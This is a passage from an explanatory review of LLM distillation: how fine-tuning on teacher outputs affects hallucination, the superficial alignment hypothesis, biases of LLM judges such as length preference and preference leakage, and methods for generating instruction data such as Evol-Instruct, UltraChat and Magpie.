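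These results show a model losing facts it used to know, but learning to guess may not be the cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared guessing with two other explanations: that the model runs out of room for facts, and that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model which countries many invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes for names.

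After training on facts about a million invented places, the model's accuracy on facts about real places dropped by 39 points when the invented names were realistic, and by no more than 4 points when they were codes. Every version added the same number of facts and trained the model to give answers it could not have known, so learning to guess or running out of capacity should have done similar damage in each case. In a smaller test with 10,000 places, Kaplan and colleagues made the names gradually less realistic, and the loss shrank from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1. They concluded that interference was the main cause. In their account, learning that the invented place Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how much the model's internal representations of the two names overlap.

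This is good evidence about forgetting, but it does little to test Gao's argument, which concerns what a model does when it never knew the answer. Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly before training.

Another test used real distilled data, which is closer to the case of an imitation model. Training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered its accuracy on a set of facts from 82.0 to 79.5 percent. With a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, accuracy instead rose to 85.2 percent, and the AlpacaEval score was slightly higher than after ordinary training. Forgetting caused by imitation data therefore seems to be small and largely avoidable.

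The best evidence on guessing comes from Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*. They split example answers into single claims and checked whether the base model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, could recall each one. For every claim, a larger model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each twice. A claim counted as known if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to at most two contradicted it. By this measure, the small model did not know roughly a fifth of the factual claims in its volunteer-written training answers.

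Becker and colleagues then trained three versions on the same prompts and the same 302 example refusals, changing only which claims the other answers kept. They asked each version for short biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known claims among the factual claims kept | Biographies declined | Claims supported, in the rest | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
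| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three versions were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge learned to decline often. This roughly fits Gao's argument. It also agrees with earlier work, reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which found that models respond to unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar facts were handled in their training examples.

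The result comes from only one model and one small dataset. The answers with only known claims were somewhat longer, and going from 50 to 0 percent made hardly any difference. The cautious version gave fewer correct facts in total because it declined so often. When Becker and colleagues tested a similar model on questions with and without answers, it also refused more of the answerable ones. Still, training on answers beyond the student's knowledge seems to teach it to answer when it should decline, and this effect looks larger than the forgetting.

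### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If fine-tuning mainly teaches a manner of answering, a few examples should be enough to teach it. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the hypothesis that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches them how to present it. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, none of which came from a teacher model. Three quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others themselves. On 300 test prompts, people rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's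 in 43 percent of cases, and as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher, in 65 percent. People also preferred the model to a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca trained on 52 times as many examples. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chats from 45.2 to 76.1 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter model, using 16 times as much training data did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of its answers.

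Zhou and colleagues noted that good examples take a lot of work to write, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could still produce a weak answer. A larger problem is that they relied on preferences and ratings, and Gudibande and colleagues had just found that good style can hide missing knowledge in such evaluations. The results from Zhou and colleagues support the claim that learning style takes few examples, but they are much weaker evidence about whether learning anything else takes more.

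In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tests with correct answers. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions. On new mathematics problems of the same kind, the LIMA student solved 14.7 percent and the mathematics student 46.5 percent. GPT-4o, acting as judge, nonetheless preferred the LIMA student's answers 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics student's only 0.24 percent. On factual questions that take two steps, however, it preferred the more accurate student.

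One study used GPT-4o to classify the errors of students trained on different amounts of data. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Across four kinds of task, accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task.

Raghavendra and colleagues called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. Their results refute the idea that a few examples are enough for every task, but they do not show whether the later examples teach new reasoning or make existing reasoning easier to use, and the paper allows for both.

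Fine-tuning can also add facts. In one experiment, training a base model on 100 news events from after its pretraining cutoff raised its score from 12 to 37 percent on questions that required combining an event with another fact. A model that had first been trained to answer such questions step by step improved from 27 to 55 percent. However, learning 100 facts by training on them directly is much easier than learning thousands that each appear once in a teacher's conversations.

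Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is style. They trained only the last layer of LLaMA 2 base models, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, to match Meta's aligned versions. This changed how the models chose words but not the computation before that layer. The retrained models recovered on average 58 percent of the aligned models' gain in mathematics and 78 percent of the gain in truthfulness, along with all of the gain on the safety tests.

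In one of their examples, the restyled model made a mistake like an imitation model's. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, it set out the problem as the aligned model did and priced each item correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694.

### Measuring superficiality in bits

Part of this disagreement comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity. For a task $T$ and a required score $\delta$, the task complexity is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score:

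$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

The term $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ is the corresponding program length when the program can also use a pretrained model with parameters $\theta$. The hypothesis is that for many useful tasks $C(T_\delta)$ is large but $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ is small, because the pretrained model already contains most of what the task requires.

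No method can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones. Their programs contained compressed prompts, compressed sets of training examples, or small sets of extra parameters. The length of each program includes this material but not standard software libraries. A program of 4,358 bits, a little over 500 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 percent on grade-school mathematics. None of the models they tested had exceeded 30 percent without help. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4 percent, and much longer ones hardly improved on that.

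This explains the finding that reasoning keeps improving with more examples. A short program can reach a good score, but a better score needs a longer program, so both sides can be right about different values of $\delta$. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also respond to Chen and colleagues by showing that training only the last layer gives long programs with low accuracy, which makes such training a poor measure of how much a model already contains.

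The restated hypothesis sets no threshold for how short a program must be, or how high a score, for a task to count as superficial, so it is hard to see what result would refute it. The reported program lengths are also only upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. The length needed for top scores varies greatly. Before full assistant training, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After that training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference, though the training had included examples from the same mathematics dataset.

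The measure also helps explain the imitation results. In the village example, the student's unavoidable loss of 0.693 nats is exactly one bit, which is needed to specify which village has which date. A prompt can supply that bit only by containing it. For a million unrelated facts, each with a thousand equally plausible answers, a program would need about ten bits per fact, or ten million bits in all. That is over 2,000 times the length of the program that took Olmo 3 to 72.2 percent. Transferring an assistant's manner, or access to skills the base model already has, can take few bits, but transferring many unrelated facts that the base model lacks cannot.

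### The 2023 conclusion today

Gudibande and colleagues listed several reasons why their conclusion might not hold. ChatGPT's training data may have included some of the test questions, which would have inflated its scores and exaggerated the gap. They had also used simple methods to collect their data. Developers have since tried richer teacher outputs, starting with the answers and explanations used to train Microsoft's Orca models. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, by Hu, Lu and colleagues, reports notable gains in reasoning from fewer than 920 distilled examples.

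Their students had also learned only from copied answers, and reinforcement learning might have improved them further. Gao had expected it to reduce guessing in particular, since an overconfident model earns less reward. Becker and colleagues found some support for this in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The model declined to write 9 of the 500 biographies after SFT, 200 after preference training, and 229 after reinforcement learning. The share of supported claims in the biographies it did write rose from 30.7 percent after SFT to 51.8 percent after reinforcement learning, partly because it declined many of the hardest ones.

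Distillation has continued since the 2023 results. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widely used in the final training of this year's leading models. According to Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, datasets of copied answers now reach around a million prompts. Lambert thinks these datasets are probably most useful when a model enters a new domain, such as research-level physics, where a stronger model's answers provide a first round of SFT and much of the work remains.

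## Why judges overrate distilled assistants

Crowd workers rated imitation models highly when their answers had the right style but the wrong facts. LLM judges have the same weakness. They also have another, because the judge is often the model that wrote the student's training data, or a closely related one.

### How a judge produces a score

An LLM judge is an ordinary assistant prompted with a question, one or more answers, and instructions for rating them. In MT-Bench, the judge scores one answer at a time, while in AlpacaEval it compares two. Zheng and colleagues describe a third method, reference-guided grading, in which the prompt also includes a correct solution. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. It still compares pairs, but records the judge's probability of preferring the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of this probability over the 805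 prompts.

There is a good case for using language models as judges, since GPT-4's verdicts in 2023 matched human votes more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But a judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two similar answers in both orders, its verdict stayed the same only 65 percent of the time. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that four open models reversed 55.4 percent of their verdicts when the order changed. Evaluators can largely cancel this effect by running each comparison in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie. Judges' other errors are harder to remove, and several favor distilled students.

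### Long answers and the length correction

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by padding 23 answers that contained lists. They put a reworded copy of each list before the original, so the copies added length but no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4.

As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo was more vulnerable to ordinary wordiness. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the model's own standard answers with those it gave when told to be concise or to include as much detail as possible. The concise answers beat the standard ones 22.9 percent of the time, and the detailed answers beat them 64.3 percent of the time.

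Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It first fits a formula to the judge's preferences, for a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$:

$$q=\mathrm{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta\ell)}}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

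Here $q$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model, and the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. The first term measures the general difference between the models, and the last accounts for prompts that are harder or easier for the baseline. In the middle term, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length matters less as the difference grows. The correction sets the middle term to zero and averages the resulting predictions over all prompts.

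Suppose the model term is −0.8, the length coefficient $\phi$ is 1, and the prompt term is zero. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is 31 percent. If the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $\tanh 1 = 0.76$, which raises the predicted win rate to 49 percent, nearly even with the baseline.

On the real test, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3 to 41.9–51.6 percent. The ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous assistants, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. Some models moved a long way in the March 2024 ranking:

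| Model | Answer length relative to baseline | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 56% | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 21.4 | 32.7 | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 128% | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 87% | 3.5 | 3.0 | down 12 |

Before the correction for length, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that gave long answers ranked well above GPT-4. Length bias can also hurt a distilled student. Correcting for it raised the win rate of Alpaca 7B, which was trained on short answers, from 2.6 to 5.9 percent. Because the bias favors students of wordy teachers, it probably exaggerated the advantage of training on ShareGPT's long answers over Alpaca's short ones.

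*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the length correction needs both short and long answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between families of judges, so a correction fitted to one family may not work for another.

Newer judges still favor length. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and rank one another's answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places out of eight, after they controlled for which model wrote it. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a longer answer can be more complete.

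### Confident structure

Correcting for length does not correct for other aspects of an assistant's style. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five qualities. Across the models they tested, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. The qualities overlap, so these figures do not prove that style caused the verdicts.

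A second experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of one 8-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13 percent. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63 percent, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because one false fact leaves most of an answer intact while a sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence. Still, 13 percent is a small penalty for a major error of the kind that imitation models make.

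LLM judges also penalize expressions of uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found this in every judge it tested, including GPT-4o. A student that expresses uncertainty when it lacks knowledge can therefore score lower than one that guesses in the teacher's authoritative tone.

### The judge's own style

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 percent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The study had too little data to establish whether this was a real bias. A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better, so a test for bias has to account for the quality of the answers.

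Awuni and colleagues measured judges' bias toward their own model family by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. They used four families of open models, and the answers from a judge's own family always came from a different model. Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points, and the average across all four families was 6.7. By comparison, the median gap between neighbors in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard was 1.09 points. Simply comparing how each judge treated its own and other families made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi unbiased, but that comparison mostly reflected how good each family's answers were.

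Ansari and colleagues used the same principle with newer models. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked those same answers. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It appeared even when the judges weren't told who had written each answer, and showing them the names slightly reduced it.

The evidence is mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten recent judges and found raw differences in both directions. GPT-5.5 scored its own output 0.86 points higher than others' output, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for other factors. The size of the bias therefore seems to depend heavily on the judge and the task.

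Familiarity is a likely cause of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues calculated how predictable each answer was to the judge. Tokens in answers from the judge's own family had about twice the probability of those from other families, and accounting for predictability removed 61 percent of the estimated family effect. SFT makes the student's answers more like the teacher's, so if the teacher is also the judge, the student's answers should be familiar to it.

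### Preference leakage

Preference leakage is the extra credit a student gets because its judge is related to its teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small base model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students two at a time.

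Li and colleagues measured it for two teachers, $i$ and $j$, by comparing the win rate each student gets from its own teacher with the average it gets from both. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}=\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right),\qquad \bar W_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

and $\bar W_j$ is the corresponding average for the other student. In one AlpacaEval 2.0 comparison, GPT-4o preferred its own student's answers 55.1 percent of the time, while Gemini preferred them only 36.8 percent of the time. The average is 45.95, and 55.1 is 19.9 percent above it. The same calculation for Gemini's student gives 16.9 percent, so the leakage score is 18.4 percent. Each judge declared its own student the winner.

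Averaged over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6 percent with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral student and 27.9 percent with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4 and 21.9 percent. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was about zero with both students, so leakage is common but not universal. The score only measures disagreement between two judges, so we can't tell from it which one is biased. When three people compared answers to 100 of the questions, Gemini appeared the most biased and Llama the least.

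Leakage weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. These figures are for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation of judge to teacher | Training | Average leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | SFT on the teacher's answers | 23.6% |
| Teacher itself trained on the judge's answers | SFT | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | SFT | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | SFT | 2.8% |
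| Same model | Teacher only ranks pairs of answers | 5.2% |

The last row suggests that students take on far more of the teacher's style by copying its text than by learning from its rankings. Leakage also rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no safe threshold. Smaller students tended to show more leakage. The score was 26.8 percent for a Llama 3 student with 1 billion parameters and 23.4 percent for one with 8 billion. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly pick up features that recur often, such as format.

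The judges did little better than chance at identifying their own students' answers. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4 percent of the time, so the teachers had left recognizable traces in their students' answers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

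In a smaller study, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found no such effect. They trained two 8-billion-parameter students on dental coaching examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If leakage grew with the amount of Claude's text, a Claude judge should have become more generous than a GPT judge as the training set grew from 1,000 examples to 3,800. No measure showed this in both students. But even the smallest training set consisted entirely of Claude's text, so the test could have missed a bias already present at 1,000 examples.

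### When GPT-4 both taught and graded

Much of the 2023 evidence on distilled assistants has this circular design. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT, and GPT-4 wrote its test questions and graded its answers. Zephyr's developers used GPT-4 to rank the training answers and to score the finished student. Li and colleagues found students of GPT models among the entries on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, all of which used GPT-4 as the judge.

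The teacher and judge overlap most directly in one of the comparisons by Wang, Ivison and colleagues, where GPT-4 was both. When GPT-4 replaced text-davinci-003 as the writer of Alpaca's answers, the student's AlpacaEval win rate nearly tripled, while its score on MMLU, which needs no judge, rose by only two points. A better teacher surely accounts for some of the gain in win rate, but preference leakage and the greater length of GPT-4's answers probably account for some too, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

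The effect on public rankings is hard to measure. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on Chatbot Arena. The difference is in the expected direction, but three models are too few to establish a cause.

### Checks that break the circle

The easiest remedy is to use an unrelated judge. *CoEval* (2026) excludes any judge from the same vendor as the tested model. For a distilled student, the rule also needs to exclude judges from the teacher's vendor, or GPT-4o could grade a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers. An unrelated judge still has the general bias toward style, which Feuer and colleagues found in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. In tests by Li and colleagues, telling a judge to be impartial did not help, but adjusting its verdicts using a separate set of human-labeled examples cut their measure of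 one-sided errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

Human experts can catch errors that crowd workers and judges miss, but they are expensive. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a judge rate every answer and people rate a sample. In the simplest case, if a judge's average is 8.0 and people rate a random sample 0.7 points lower than the judge did, the corrected average is 7.3. Human ratings are an imperfect standard too, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that researchers do not agree on how to collect them.

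Tasks with verifiable answers avoid most of the problem. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in two orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, but in only 3 when the prompt included a correct solution. Li and colleagues also found the least leakage on mathematics questions. Tests with known answers measure something different from judges' preferences. Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 between Arena-Hard and HELM, a collection of such tests.

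Researchers often skip these checks. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. In 2025, 46 percent used an LLM judge and 43 percent used human evaluation, but only 16 percent compared the judge's verdicts with people's. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on how models express uncertainty. Of these, 61 relied on automated judges of correctness, and 14 of those 61 checked the judge against people. Neither survey is specific to distillation. Even studies of judge bias can lack this check. Ansari and colleagues published before finishing their physician review, and no dental expert had graded the answers that DeShong and colleagues used.

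## Using the teacher to write the instructions

A distillation dataset can teach a student only the tasks its prompts cover. If every prompt is a request for a poem, the student will learn little algebra, however capable the teacher is. Developers have therefore put as much work into the prompts as into the answers, and they often have the teacher write both.

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the prompts can matter. They had one teacher, Llama 3 8B Instruct, write two datasets of 100,000 examples, and trained a copy of the Llama 3 8B base model on each. They made the first dataset with Self-Instruct, which generates new tasks from a few handwritten ones, and the second with their own method, which needs no starting tasks. The student trained on the Self-Instruct data had a length-controlled win rate of 7.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the other student had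 20.2 percent. The researchers found that the Self-Instruct tasks mostly followed the patterns of the handwritten ones. The two methods also request answers in different ways, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

Another experiment with the Magpie data suggests that a student improves mainly on the subjects its training data covers. The data contained little mathematics, and a student trained on 300,000 examples solved 47.9 percent of a set of grade-school math problems. Adding 150,000 instructions on mathematics, coding and reasoning raised this to 63.1 percent. Its scores on six other tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense, changed by between −1.7 and +4.2 points.

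### Evol-Instruct

People seldom write difficult prompts, because few annotators are experts and hard questions take effort to invent. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct to fill this gap. In this method, a language model rewrites simple instructions into harder ones over several rounds. The developers started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and used ChatGPT for the rewriting and the answers. One round works as follows:

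1. For each instruction, the program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random. Five of them make the instruction harder: they add a constraint, deepen or broaden the question, replace general concepts with specific ones, demand more steps of reasoning, or add material such as code or a database table. The sixth produces a new instruction in the same field, of similar length and difficulty but on a rarer subject.
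2. ChatGPT answers the new instruction.
3. The program removes failed rewrites. A rewrite fails if ChatGPT judges it equivalent to the original, if the answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, if the answer consists only of punctuation and very common words, or if the instruction contains leftovers from the rewriting prompt, such as the words "rewritten prompt".
4. Successful rewrites become the starting point for the next round. Where a rewrite failed, the old instruction goes back into the pool for another attempt.

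When the developers prompted for harder instructions, they asked for versions only "a bit harder" and generally allowed 10 to 20 extra words. They wanted difficulty to rise slowly because they expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to make the student worse at other requests.

Here is how an invented instruction might change over three rounds:

| Round | Operation | Instruction |
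|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Suggest a soup for dinner. |
| 1 | Add a constraint | Suggest a soup for dinner that someone with a severe dairy allergy can safely eat. |
| 2 | Demand more reasoning | Suggest a soup for dinner that someone with a severe dairy allergy can safely eat, then scale the recipe from four people to seven and work out the cost per person. |
| 3 | Create a new instruction | Plan a day of meals for six people in a mountain hut without electricity, using only ingredients that keep for a month, and calculate the weight each person has to carry. |

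All four versions stay in the dataset, each with its own answer, so the student trains on both easy and hard instructions. A rewrite such as "Recommend a soup for tonight's dinner" should fail because it adds nothing new.

Four rounds took 624,000 requests to ChatGPT and produced 250,000 examples. Only one operation in six changes the subject, but if no rewrite failed, about 52 percent of the starting instructions would change subject at least once over four rounds, since $1-(5/6)^4 = 0.52$.

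The rule about "sorry" is meant to filter out instructions that ChatGPT could not handle. It also removes short refusals, so a student trained on this data probably sees few examples of declining a harmful request.

### How WizardLM compared with ChatGPT

WizardLM is LLaMA 7B trained on 70,000 of these examples, about the same as the number of conversations used to train Vicuna. To keep the teacher constant, the developers also retrained Alpaca on answers from ChatGPT. Ten annotators then ranked the answers that WizardLM, Alpaca, Vicuna 7B and ChatGPT gave to 218 prompts covering 29 skills, without knowing which model wrote which.

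WizardLM's win rate against Vicuna was 12.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate. On Vicuna's own 80 questions, the margin was 3.8 points. Against ChatGPT, WizardLM won 28.0 percent of comparisons and lost 40.8 percent, but on prompts rated at least 8 out of 10 for difficulty, it won 42.9 percent and lost 35.0 percent.

The result on hard prompts is weak evidence that the student outdid its teacher. If each difficulty level had the same number of prompts, only about 65 of the 218 would count as hard, and the lead would be five prompts. GPT-4 also disagreed with the annotators and preferred ChatGPT's answers on the hard prompts. The developers explain the disagreement by saying that people like tidy, vivid formatting and gave extra credit for code that ran. The first reason counts against the result, because imitation models copy formatting most easily.

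One of the published examples, rated 10 out of 10 for difficulty, asked for a simple version control system in C++. WizardLM wrote a long program and a neat explanation, but the program would not compile because it gave a variable and a function in the same class the same name. The retrained Alpaca opened with "As an AI language model, I cannot write code" and then listed general advice.

GPT-4 gave WizardLM 78 percent of ChatGPT's score on average, and more than 90 percent on 17 of the 29 skills. WizardLM did worst in coding, mathematics and reasoning. Like Vicuna's 92 percent, these ratios make large differences look small. The test also had only 218 prompts, so each skill's figure is based on seven or eight prompts on average.

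### Simulated conversations and stock phrases

Evol-Instruct produces single questions. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced UltraChat, a dataset of whole conversations, none of them collected from users. One copy of ChatGPT plays the user and another answers.

The opening lines fall into three groups. The first contains questions about the world. ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics, 30 to 50 subtopics for each topic, and ten questions for each subtopic, then expanded every question into ten more. Other questions in this group are about the 10,000 Wikidata entries (people, places and things) that appear most often in Wikipedia. The second group contains requests for 20 kinds of writing, and the third contains requests to work on an existing text from the web, such as by summarizing or translating it.

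The copy of ChatGPT that played the user tended to start acting as the assistant if it saw only the conversation so far. Ding and colleagues therefore gave it a personality and, in writing tasks, reminded it of the conversation's purpose. They also deleted exchanges of "Thank you" and "You're welcome" because these made the simulated users sound too polite. The finished dataset had 1,468,352 conversations, with an average of 3.8 turns each.

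LLaMA 13B trained on UltraChat scored 9.02 out of 10 on questions written mostly by GPT-4, and Vicuna scored 8.96. The difference is negligible because each model's scores typically varied by more than ten times as much from one question to the next. ChatGPT was also both the teacher and the judge that gave the scores.

When Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr's first stage on all 1.47 million conversations, the student capitalized words incorrectly and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They corrected capitalization errors in about 5 percent of the data and filtered for helpful answers without such disclaimers. This left about 200,000 conversations, roughly 14 percent of the dataset.

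Teknium's OpenHermes datasets merge existing collections instead of generating new ones. According to the model's Hugging Face page, the first version had 242,000 entries, mainly from GPT-4, including 70,000 Evol-Instruct examples and sets for coding and roleplay. Its filters removed refusals, disclaimers and "As an AI" answers. In *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*, Willison describes the later version as a file of more than a million examples from several sources.

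Stock phrases have remained a problem in newer data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that prompts mentioning a knowledge cutoff date were associated with made-up cutoff dates and with answers that began "As an AI language model". Filtering out these prompts and making other small changes reduced the set from 939,104 prompts to 866,138. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that Google's filters remove mistaken self-identification, as well as duplicates, some personal information, and unsafe or toxic output.

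A filter that removes every disclaimer and refusal removes honest admissions of a limit along with useless hedges. Gemma 4's developers added data that encourages hedging and refusals to reduce made-up facts, and found that this improved factuality without lowering other scores. This result fits Becker and colleagues' finding that a student's training answers affect how often it declines a question it cannot answer.

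### Magpie

Magpie uses the template that marks the start and end of each turn in a conversation. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 Instruct only the marker that opens the user's turn and let it continue the text. A plausible continuation is a user's request, so the model writes one. It might write "What material should I use to build a nest?" followed by the marker that ends the turn. The researchers then sent the request back to the model in the normal way to get the answer.

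It isn't obvious why this works, because developers usually leave prompts out of the SFT loss and so don't directly train the assistant to write them. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model nevertheless retains some memory of the instructions it has seen. They generated instructions at several high temperatures, which made the instructions more varied and difficult but slightly lower in quality. They also steered the instructions towards subjects such as mathematics by describing the assistant's purpose before the opening marker.

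The method requires control over the exact input, so Xu and colleagues used models with open weights. They produced 3 million examples with the 8-billion-parameter model at $0.12 per thousand, and 1 million with the 70-billion-parameter model at $1.10 per thousand. Alpaca's examples cost almost $10 per thousand.

Xu and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 8B base model on their own data and on older datasets. The UltraChat data is the cleaned version, and WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The conversation scores are win rates, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

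| Training data | Teacher | Examples | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 |
| WildChat | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 | 48.8 |
| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT | 143,000 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 42.9 |
| UltraChat | ChatGPT | 208,000 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 50.6 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Mixed | 1 million | 12.9 | 8.2 | 67.0 |
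| Magpie, filtered | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Meta's own assistant training | Not distilled from one teacher | Over 10 million | 22.9 | 20.6 | 71.7 |

Magpie was far ahead of the other open datasets in conversation, and its student beat Meta's own assistant version of the same base model on AlpacaEval. Magpie was among the weakest in mathematics, where OpenHermes 2.5 was the best open dataset, perhaps because it drew on so many sources.

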